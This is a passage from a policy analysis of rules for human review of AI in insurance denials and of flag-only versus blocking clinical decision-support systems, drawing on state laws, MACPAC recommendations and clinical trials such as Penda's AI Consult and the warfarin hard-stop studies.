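Since July 2026, Iowa's *House File 2635* has allowed insurers' reviewers to use AI for a first look at a request, but not as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading it on medical necessity. For requests made from January 2027, a clinician in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting clinician must decide every denial or downgrade and sign a statement of the reasons. The requesting clinician can then demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days, and a different reviewer must handle any appeal. In California, insurers' associations had opposed a same-specialty rule, arguing that it would add costs and that existing law already required competent reviewers, and the final law requires only that reviewers be competent.

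### "Not the sole basis" and "a clinician must decide"

The difference between the two Iowa rules matters because an insurer can satisfy a sole-basis rule by adding almost anything to the software's output. People often treat the rules as equivalent, and summaries of the laws blur them. The Kansas Legislative Research Department, for example, describes SB 1120 as restricting AI as the "sole means" of denial, although the ban in the statute has no such qualifier. The table applies three types of rule to four ways of issuing a denial. Its answers are interpretations of the wording that no court has tested.

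| How the denial happens | AI may not be the sole basis | A clinician must decide | The clinician must also use independent judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system denies alone | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A simple if-then rule denies alone | Probably allowed | Breach | Breach |
| AI recommends denial and an unlicensed clerk agrees | Arguably allowed | Breach | Breach |
| AI recommends denial and a doctor signs within seconds | Arguably allowed | Arguably allowed | Probably a breach, but hard to prove |

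Systems built on if-then rules are probably the most important case in practice. The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed mostly used rules-based algorithms, not machine learning, and one patient advocate described a coding error in a state's algorithm that led to denials for many people. A ban on denials based solely on AI may miss such a system entirely, but requiring a clinician to decide covers it without having to define AI.

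Neither rule specifies how carefully the clinician must review a case. California and Washington list what she has to consider, and Arizona requires her judgment to be independent. But none of the four laws sets a minimum time per case, limits a reviewer's caseload or requires her to read the file before she sees the software's recommendation. Guidance from the California Department of Insurance is mostly about discrimination and the information a tool may use, and it sets no standard for the depth of review either.

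Washington's reporting requirement has a similar gap. Insurers there must report what percentage of their denials involved AI, which will show how common such denials are. To tell whether clinicians are really deciding, a regulator would need to know what share of proposed denials they reverse. An insurer whose reviewers reverse 1 in 10 might simply have worse software than one whose reviewers reverse 1 in 1,000, but a rate as low as 1 in 1,000 should still prompt someone to read a sample of the files.

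### The MACPAC recommendation

Federal rules for Medicaid managed-care plans already require that an "individual" with appropriate expertise make any decision to deny a service or to authorise less than the clinician requested. The word implies a human, but the rule doesn't mention automation, and the states and plans that MACPAC interviewed didn't consider the rule clear guidance. Some were reluctant to automate at all because they feared that later federal rules would force an expensive redesign.

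In June 2026, MACPAC recommended that the federal government issue guidance clarifying that a qualified person must review and authorise every denial or reduction based on medical necessity, including those "proposed by automated systems". Automated tools could not make such decisions alone, and each decision would have to be based on the individual patient's needs. MACPAC adds that the guidance could also confirm that automated tools may review, route and approve requests.

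The recommendation would change little at most managed-care plans, which say they already work this way. It would matter more in fee-for-service Medicaid, where the state pays providers directly and no equivalent rule exists. MACPAC wants the government to amend the fee-for-service regulations. It also wants guidance on using existing oversight processes to monitor automation, and it urges states to require plans by contract to disclose how they use automation. In MACPAC's interviews, no state reported routinely collecting this information, and several interviewees said a state might notice automation only if denial rates changed visibly.

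The wording of the proposed guidance could weaken the safeguard. The existing regulation requires an expert to *make* the decision, while the guidance would require an expert to *review and authorise* it. A doctor who approves a denial drafted by software clearly does the latter, but only arguably the former. MACPAC may have intended no difference, and it acknowledges that reviewers may not be thorough or may be biased towards agreeing with the software. But this wording would make it harder to argue that a quick signature doesn't satisfy the regulation.

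### Plans outside the state laws, and federal preemption

Most Americans with insurance through a private employer get no protection from these state laws. Many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), generally exempts these *self-insured* plans from state insurance rules. Most workers with employer cover are in one, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). ERISA does require a "full and fair" review of claims, but the federal government hasn't explained what that means when software reviews them. The government has challenged bulk denials at least once, when the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims without assessing each patient's medical need. The case ended in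 a settlement that compensated patients.

Other gaps are smaller. Washington's legislators wrote that they intend to extend their protections to Medicaid managed-care plans "as soon as feasible", so patients in those plans are not yet covered. For Medicare Advantage plans, a separate federal rule requires a health professional to review every medical-necessity denial. The federal government is also testing AI review in traditional Medicare through a programme called WISeR.

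Federal law could also override, or *preempt*, state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would be invalid where they conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out in late November that none of these is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. The state rules on insurance review therefore remain in force.

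Congress could override state rules on who may deny care, but the leading bill probably wouldn't. A June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, now the main proposal, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for deployers. An insurer that uses an AI tool to review requests is a deployer, so a rule about who may deny care should survive. An insurer that builds its own tools might argue that it is also a developer and that Washington State's audit requirement no longer binds it. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since called for "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws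 in place.

Arizona's wording looks safest under any of these proposals. It forbids medical directors from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation, so it regulates medical directors and would be hard to attack as an AI law.

### Objections and replies

Insurers introduced prior authorization to prevent unnecessary care, and software that can only approve might let more of it through. Estimates of wasteful spending in American health care run from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year, according to MACPAC, and some studies have found that prior authorization lowers costs without harming quality. Doctors' offices are also automating their requests, and in one case study generative AI cut the time to draft one for orthopaedic surgery from 1–2 hours to 10 minutes. If one program writes requests to fit the coverage rules and another approves whatever fits, a well-written request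 is weaker evidence that the patient needs the operation.

Supporters can reply that an insurer pays for wrong approvals, so it has a financial reason to keep automatic approval strict and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Washington's law strengthens that incentive because it prevents insurers, in most circumstances, from reversing an approval after the patient has received care. The incentive could even make insurers too cautious and leave more patients waiting for human review.

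The reply is more convincing for wasteful care than for harmful care, because the patient bears most of the harm. In insurance, though, a clinician has already examined the patient and recommended the treatment, so an automatic approval only lets that treatment go ahead. When software renews a prescription at a patient's request, there may be no such recommendation. The argument for approve-or-escalate is therefore weaker for prescribing than for insurance, even if the software is equally accurate in both.

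A more damaging criticism is that the human signature may be a formality, in which case the rule would only let the insurer put a doctor's name on the software's decision. Mello and colleagues warn of a "toothless human-in-the-loop". A reviewer given evidence that software has assembled and summarised may form a view before she opens the file, and her employer may press her to follow the recommendation. Reviewers were signing too quickly even before the recent wave of AI. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials in 2022.

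Part of the reply is that even a hasty signature identifies someone. An appeal, a complaint to a licensing board or a lawsuit is easier when a named doctor has given written reasons. How much this helps depends on the details of the rule. In Arizona, the medical director no longer has to sign the denial physically as of September 2025, although the insurer must keep an internal record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. That record can help a regulator, but it doesn't give the patient's doctor a name to call.

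Mello and colleagues propose a more substantial fix. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the complex ones without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. This is stricter than any of the four state laws, all of which would let a reviewer start from the software's proposed denial. Mello and colleagues accept that it would also give up some of the savings. Their proposal follows from the argument for approve-only systems, because if a case is escalated for human judgment, it makes little sense to show the reviewer the software's conclusion first.

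Cheaper review may also lead insurers to require prior authorization for more services. Suppose an insurer is considering requiring it for a scan that 1,000 members need each year. A clinician's review costs $50, and reviewing every request would produce 20 refusals that save $1,000 each. The insurer would spend $50,000 to save $20,000, so it doesn't require authorization. If software could approve 800 requests at almost no cost and escalate the other 200, including the 20 that the clinician would refuse, review would cost about $10,000 and the requirement would become profitable. The software would refuse no one, but 200 members would have to wait for an answer, and 20 of them wouldn't get a scan that previously needed no permission. Mello and colleagues describe the same fear, that cheaper reviews "could supercharge a flawed process".

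A ban on automated refusal limits this effect but does not prevent it. If the software could also refuse alone, the insurer would save the remaining $10,000, and prior authorization would be profitable for almost any service where refusals save money. To stop prior authorization from spreading, legislators have to restrict which services can require it. Iowa's law does some of this. From January 2027, insurers there may not require prior authorization for cancer screening that follows national guidelines, or for a life-threatening emergency that develops while a patient is in hospital.

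Finally, the software may become better than the reviewers. One MACPAC interviewee expected AI to make faster and more accurate decisions than clinicians. If so, requiring human review would add mistakes as well as cost. Better accuracy would weaken the argument based on faulty data and coding errors, but it would have little effect on the arguments based on incentives and the duty to explain a refusal. MACPAC wants regular reassessment as the technology changes.

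## The case for systems that only flag

A flag-only system leaves every decision to a human, including the easy approvals that an approve-or-escalate system would make alone. Its supporters think the extra work is worthwhile, mainly because the clinician has information about the patient that the software lacks.

### The argument

Vyonne Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. Software checking her notes picked up his raised heart rate and prompted her to examine his heart. She listened to his chest, which the software couldn't do, and heard a whoosh. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Njeri says that without the prompt she would have sent him home.

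Clinicians also know when the record is wrong. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, collects the reasons they give for dismissing drug alerts. Some say the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction, and others say the recorded allergy is a mistake or the medication list is out of date. When a warning is based on a faulty record, a system that only flags lets the clinician dismiss it and carry on, while a system that blocks would stop the order.

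A flag-only system also keeps responsibility with a licensed person who can explain the decision. Supporters want that person to be responsible for approvals as well as refusals, because approving the wrong prescription can injure the patient. Most clinicians in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues did not support AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off, even for low-risk refills.

Finally, a mistaken flag takes seconds to dismiss, while a mistaken decision can deprive a patient of a needed drug or cause worse harm, so a flagging system can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose that reading a flag takes ten seconds, that preventing an error is worth an hour of a clinician's time, and that clinicians act on half of the correct flags. A flag is then worth raising if it has more than about a 1 in 180 chance of being correct. This calculation is weakest in assuming that clinicians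 will still act on half of the correct flags when 179 out of every 180 flags are wrong.

### What regulators ask of the human

American law favours flag-only software by exempting much of it from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out four conditions for this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information such as patient records and guidelines. It must support a health professional or make recommendations to one. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

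The FDA interprets the third condition to exclude software intended to replace or direct a clinician's judgment. A drug-interaction warning to a doctor qualifies for the exemption, but software that advises patients does not. The agency generally expects the software to offer several options. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the software can recommend it alone, and the agency will not enforce the device rules as long as the software meets the other conditions for exemption. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is still regulated.

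Time pressure limits how much a clinician can check. The National Law Review reports that the FDA now considers the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency also recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what data it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm.

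These conditions concern the developer's intent and place no duty on the clinician. A warning could meet them even if doctors dismissed it 95% of the time or obeyed it without reading it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them, with safeguards proportional to each system's risks, autonomy and context, as the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises it. Under the wording in *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it "in any particular situation", stop the system, and stay aware of her tendency to over-rely on it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that she should understand what the system can and cannot do.

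Article 14 therefore requires more of the human than the American exemption does, but she doesn't have to decide every case. An approve-or-escalate system could probably comply if someone could monitor its approvals and intervene. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since a clinician can know about it and still be too busy to check.

### How alert fatigue develops

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in clinicians' attention when they see too many warnings. It usually begins when a designer reasonably sets a low threshold because missing a dangerous order seems much worse than raising a false alarm. Dangerous orders are rare, so most of the additional alerts are false. Clinicians learn that dismissing an alert is nearly always right, so they start dismissing alerts without reading them, including the true ones.

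Suppose doctors at a hospital write 10,000 drug orders, of which 50 are dangerous. The table compares two thresholds for the same software.

| All figures assumed | Strict threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders flagged | 30 | 45 |
| Safe orders flagged | 70 | 1,455 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 30% | 3% |
| Share of true alerts that clinicians act on | 80% | 40% |
| Dangerous orders stopped | 24 | 18 |
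| Time spent on false alarms, at ten seconds each | 12 minutes | 4 hours |

The low threshold detects 15 more dangerous orders than the strict one but stops six fewer. It would stop more only if clinicians still acted on more than 53% of true alerts. A designer who tests the software on old records would see only the improvement in detection, because doctors pay less attention to alerts only after they start using it.

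Researchers largely agree on why clinicians dismiss alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms get clinicians into the habit of dismissing alerts, which leads them to overlook true ones. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* explains dismissal as a shift from deliberate thinking to quick rules of thumb. It cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study is only weak evidence that frequent alerts cause inattention, because a busy ward could produce both.

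### Override rates

Across the 23 studies in the 2020 review, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, but an override is often the right decision. Reviewers who checked overrides against patients' charts and guidelines judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert. Each study used its own criteria, which probably explains some of this range.

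The override rate alone is a poor measure of safety. In a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, included in the review, clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts, and reviewers agreed with 92% of those overrides. Clinicians overrode 60% of drug-interaction alerts, but reviewers agreed with only 12% of those overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have tried to fix the drug-allergy alerts instead of the drug-interaction alerts. Only five of the review's 23 studies examined harm to patients, and all five reported more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

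Clinicians may also override an alert because they plan to deal with the problem later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time. Their most common reason was that they planned to measure the blood pressure again, which is a sensible response to one high reading.

Some clinicians clearly read the alerts they receive. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, and about 4% when the patient had not. Past use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for such a patient, but clinicians who dismissed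 alerts out of habit would not have produced so large a difference.

### The NSAID and warfarin trial

One way to discourage careless dismissal is to require clinicians to respond to the alert. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, which covered orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) such as ibuprofen. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding.

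The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007 and randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts. The control group saw a commercial alert that needed no response. The other group saw a customized alert that prompted them for a reason if they wanted to proceed, according to the trial's registration details on Syfrah. Strom and colleagues counted it as a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert.

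The customized alert succeeded 25% of the time (114 of 464 alerts) and the passive one 28% (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customized alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). This result is compatible with a modest benefit or a considerable harm, but it doesn't support the idea that asking for a reason makes clinicians reconsider. Clinicians may have learned which reason was quickest to enter. In a similar trial, an alert that nearly stopped the order had a much larger effect, which is part of the case for blocking.

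### AI Consult in Kenya

The software that prompted Njeri is AI Consult, which the clinic network Penda Health built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. When an officer finishes filling in a field such as diagnosis or medications, the software sends the notes to the model and shows its answer as a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge, but she can then proceed without changing anything, so even red is a soft stop.

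Penda worked hard on the alert thresholds. In early tests, red alerts appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. Clinicians had to request advice from an older version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the other half, the tool ran silently so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. After an initial month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment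 errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it.

Installing the software achieved little by itself. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance. At the start, clinicians who could see the alerts left a red one unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see them. Penda then arranged coaching from respected colleagues and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. Their unresolved rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at 40%. This suggests that managers can reduce alert fatigue, at least over seven weeks, although the clinicians who had ignored the most alerts were ignoring more of them again by the end.

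The error reductions are probably real but somewhat overstated. The physicians rated written notes, and the software prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately better than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Patients' reports hardly differed, with 3.8% of those in the AI group saying they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group.

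The study also recorded the kind of failure that most worries critics of flag-only systems. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), tested whether AI Consult benefited patients in a randomized trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds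 of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. Michigan Public reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the raw rate was slightly higher with AI. A co-author told the broadcaster that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts is more informative about flag-only design. An expert panel rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians in the trial were given no added incentives to use the tool. If the panel was right, clinicians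 often ignored good advice, which counts against the claim that they will usually use their own knowledge to correct the software.

### Guardrailed AMIE

At Penda the clinician forms a view and the software checks it. Google reversed that order with AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a *guardrailed* version that interviews the patient but must not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second AI agent screens each reply and rewrites any that contain either. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician can edit both, and the patient receives the message only if the physician authorises it. The physician can instead ask for a follow-up consultation.

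The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. They compared AMIE with a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all working under the same restrictions. The supervising physicians did not know who had conducted each interview. After supervision, the leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of AMIE's cases, 53.3% of the early-career physicians' and 63.3% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants'. Supervising AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study.

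These results show that the AI was good at interviewing and drafting, but the evidence in favor of the supervision is much weaker. Physicians' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and worsened it in 21.7%. Independent raters approved of the supervisor's final decision in only half of AMIE's cases. The guardrail also failed in 10% of the AI's conversations, where raters found individual medical advice given before any physician had seen the case.

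Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. Clinicians don't normally take a history by text while avoiding all advice, and the supervisors had no chance to examine anyone. Still, the claim that the clinician knows more than the software is weakest in this design, because almost everything the supervisor knows about the patient comes from the AI's interview. She can read the full transcript, but doing so carefully in every case would use up much of the time saved.

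### What the human must still do

A flag-only system leaves more work to humans in some settings than in others. A doctor who orders a drug has to make that decision anyway, so the software adds only the time she spends on alerts. But when a patient requests a renewal or a laboratory machine produces a result, a human has to handle every case only because the software can't approve any. In the earlier worked example, those extra reviews caught very few bad requests. The case for flag-only systems is therefore much stronger for checking clinicians' orders than for handling routine renewals or test results.

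Even with orders, the time adds up. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. If every visit took that much longer, clinicians would spend about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided. That may be worthwhile, but Njeri's team can see five or six patients an hour, and the extra time makes the next patient wait longer. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the added time may be much smaller when nobody is pressing clinicians to resolve alerts, though the benefit may be smaller too.

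### Whether better models would restore attention

A more accurate model would raise fewer false alarms, but the improvement would have to be large because dangerous orders are rare. In the example with 50 dangerous orders in 10,000, the low threshold flagged 14.6% of safe orders. For half of the alerts to be true while the software still caught 45 dangerous orders, it could flag only 0.45% of safe ones, about 97% fewer. Language models may achieve this for some types of alert, because they can read in the notes that a patient has already tolerated a drug.

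Other false alarms have causes that a better model can't remove. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of carefully designed alerts for blood thinners, 6.6% of alerts were false because the record was incomplete. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that fires when a physician opens the medication review before the pharmacist has finished their part. The review is indeed incomplete, but the physician can't do anything about it.

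The Kenyan evidence also suggests that accuracy isn't enough to get clinicians to follow alerts. Experts judged more than nine in ten red alerts sound, but clinicians fully followed few of them. The number of alerts may be one reason. In the first study, between 35% and 45% of visits in the AI group triggered a red alert at the first check. Even correct advice can be tiring when it comes that often and requires work the clinician has no time to do.

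Better models could make clinicians less attentive in another way. AI Consult shows a green tick when it finds no problem, because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming. The tick has no formal authority, but a clinician who trusts it may stop looking for errors. The physician raters still found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the software's final rating for treatment was green. If clinicians relied on the tick, flag-only software would in effect be approving those treatments.

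Some researchers propose software that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores and stops showing them. The review of alert fatigue found this feasible at single hospitals. The software would reduce the number of alerts, but it treats a dismissal as evidence that the alert was useless. In Nanji and colleagues' study, reviewers disagreed with 88% of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts, so software trained on those overrides would learn to hide warnings that clinicians needed. A hospital could reduce this risk by having pharmacists review a sample of dismissals and training the software only on the ones they judged correct.

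## The case for systems that can block

A flag-only system depends on clinicians to act on its warnings, and they often don't. A blocking system stops the order from going through if nobody responds to the warning.

### The argument

A clinician who is tired, rushed or interrupted is more likely both to order the wrong drug and to dismiss the flag on that order. Flags therefore tend to fail when patients most need them. A hard stop blocks the order whether or not the clinician reads the flag.

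Some orders are also almost never right. Brian Strom, who led the warfarin alert trial described earlier, thinks hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. His example, in International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, is an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Injecting the chemotherapy drug vincristine into the spinal fluid is an even clearer case, because it nearly always kills the patient. Almost nothing a clinician knows about the patient could make orders like these right, so the main argument for flag-only systems, that clinicians know things the software doesn't, rarely applies to them.

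The earlier decision rule also supports blocking here, because sending a certainly bad request to a reviewer only adds work and the risk that she will approve it.

Few alerts are anywhere near that certain. If the hospital in the earlier example turned its strict-threshold alerts into hard stops, it would stop 30 dangerous orders instead of 24 but also hold up 70 safe ones. That is about 12 safe orders held up for each extra dangerous order stopped. With the low threshold, it would hold up 1,455 safe orders. The case for blocking therefore supports only a short list of blocks with very accurate triggers.

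### The trial of warfarin and an antibiotic

Strom and colleagues published a second randomised trial in 2010, of an alert that clinicians couldn't simply dismiss. The alert covered orders combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim). Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine, which ran the hospitals, quotes Strom as calling this interaction one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

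The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians. When a clinician in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, she saw a pop-up message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, she could get round the block by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. The researchers therefore called it a "nearly" hard stop. In the control group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician to express concern, which was the hospitals' normal practice.

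Strom and colleagues counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts in the intervention group (111 of 194) and 13.5% in the control group (20 of 148). After adjustment, the odds that a clinician would persist with the order under the hard stop were 0.12 times those in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). This was a large improvement on the earlier trial's request for a reason, which had no measurable effect.

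The trial ended early, in February 2007, after six months. Four patients in the intervention group had needed one of the drugs promptly and not received it. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, which the hospital's infectious disease specialists had recommended, and another never started it. The two warfarin patients waited one day and three days. These details come from the full paper, as described in a physician's blog post, *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010). Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed as a result, though the researchers considered the delays clinically important. The hospitals abandoned the alert, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016).

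The hospitals' ethics board initially rejected the study because it thought the hard stop was so obviously effective that leaving the control group with phone calls would be unethical. It later approved the study on condition that the researchers monitor patients for harm and stop early if they found any. The researchers discovered the delays through this monitoring. A hospital that had installed the same alert without a trial might have seen only the fall in dangerous orders.

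### Why a sound rule failed four patients

If the hard-stop group had behaved like the control group, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The block therefore stopped roughly 85 extra orders, or about 21 for each delay. The benefit could easily outweigh the delays, but the trial did not measure bleeding, so whether it did is unknown.

A rule that reduces harm on average can still greatly increase it for a recognisable group of patients. Suppose that 100 patients are about to receive both drugs, and that the combination gives each a 2% chance of a serious bleed. For 95 of them, another antibiotic would work just as well. The other five have an infection that this antibiotic clearly treats best, and going without it for three days gives each a 10% chance of equally serious harm. On average, blocking all 100 orders prevents two bleeds and causes 0.5 cases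 of other serious harm. But it raises the risk for each of those five patients from 2% to 10%. Letting only their orders through would reduce the expected harm from 0.5 cases to 0.1.

The Philadelphia alert had little chance of telling such patients apart, because it fired on the names of two drugs and accepted only one medical reason, preventing one type of pneumonia. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals received both drugs, and Strom accepted that this was sometimes warranted, for instance in people with HIV. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital wrote that the antibiotic is the best single drug for some serious infections. He judged that the delay put these patients at more risk than the combination did, as International Business Times reports. The combination can also be manageable in hospital, where staff can test clotting frequently.

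The phone call should have protected these patients, but Strom thought that the clinicians probably got distracted partway through and never made it. This weakens the argument that blocks work even when the human is tired or rushed. A distracted clinician may ignore a flag and give a patient a dangerous drug, or forget about a block and leave a patient without a necessary drug. Blocking therefore helps only when giving the dangerous drug is the worse or more common error.

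The trial's main measure also hid this failure. It counted a block as a success if the clinician did not reorder within ten minutes, whether the clinician had reconsidered or forgotten. The four delayed orders were presumably among the 111. A hospital will make the same mistake if it evaluates a block by how many orders disappear without also checking what the patients received instead.

### The 2018 review and workarounds

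TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a 2018 review by Yale University researchers of 32 articles on hard stops. Of 15 studies that measured how care was delivered, 11 found an improvement. Individual studies reported fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer drug hypersensitivity reactions and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. How often patients' health improved is less clear, because TechTarget reports better outcomes in 88% of studies in one place and better patient health outcomes in half of studies in another.

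Only four of the studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, both kinds of alert did better than no alert, but neither did better than the other. Only one comparison measured an effect on the delivery of care, and in it the hard stop saved more money on duplicate laboratory tests. None compared rates of adverse events. The evidence that hard stops change clinicians' behaviour more than soft stops is therefore fairly good, but the review offers no direct evidence that they cause less harm.

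Clinicians also found ways to avoid the blocks. Ten studies reported on users' experience, and three found poor acceptance. In one, a hospital's note template required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before finishing the note. Doctors stopped using the template, and documentation did not improve. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In the third, many doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this produced inaccurate and contradictory records.

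A false entry can do more damage than a dismissed warning, because it stays in the patient's record and later software may rely on it. The Philadelphia alert had a similar weakness, since a clinician could have avoided the phone call by falsely entering *Pneumocystis* prevention as the reason, although there is no report that anyone did. A narrow list of accepted reasons blocks some legitimate orders and gives clinicians with other reasons an incentive to lie.

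Two further studies in the review reported that clinicians accepted the hard stops well, and one attributed this to how rarely the stops appeared. This suggests that the number of blocks matters as well as their accuracy, since each new block makes the others more annoying. Hospitals with better acceptance had also involved users in designing the alerts and revised them quickly after complaints.

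### Blocks on tests for *C. difficile*

Hospitals have since widely used hard stops on tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Many people carry it without being ill. If a laxative caused a patient's diarrhoea, a positive test can lead to antibiotics she doesn't need.

*Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs at a 652-bed hospital where 35 of 89 patients with positive C. difficile tests had recently taken laxatives. The hospital first introduced a soft stop, and for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. The infection ratio, which compares reported infections with the number expected, did not change. The hospital then introduced a hard stop, which made it impossible to order the test for a patient on laxatives,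 and the ratio fell quickly. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier alert at UNC Medical Center also had no effect, and that the hospital then turned to a hard stop.

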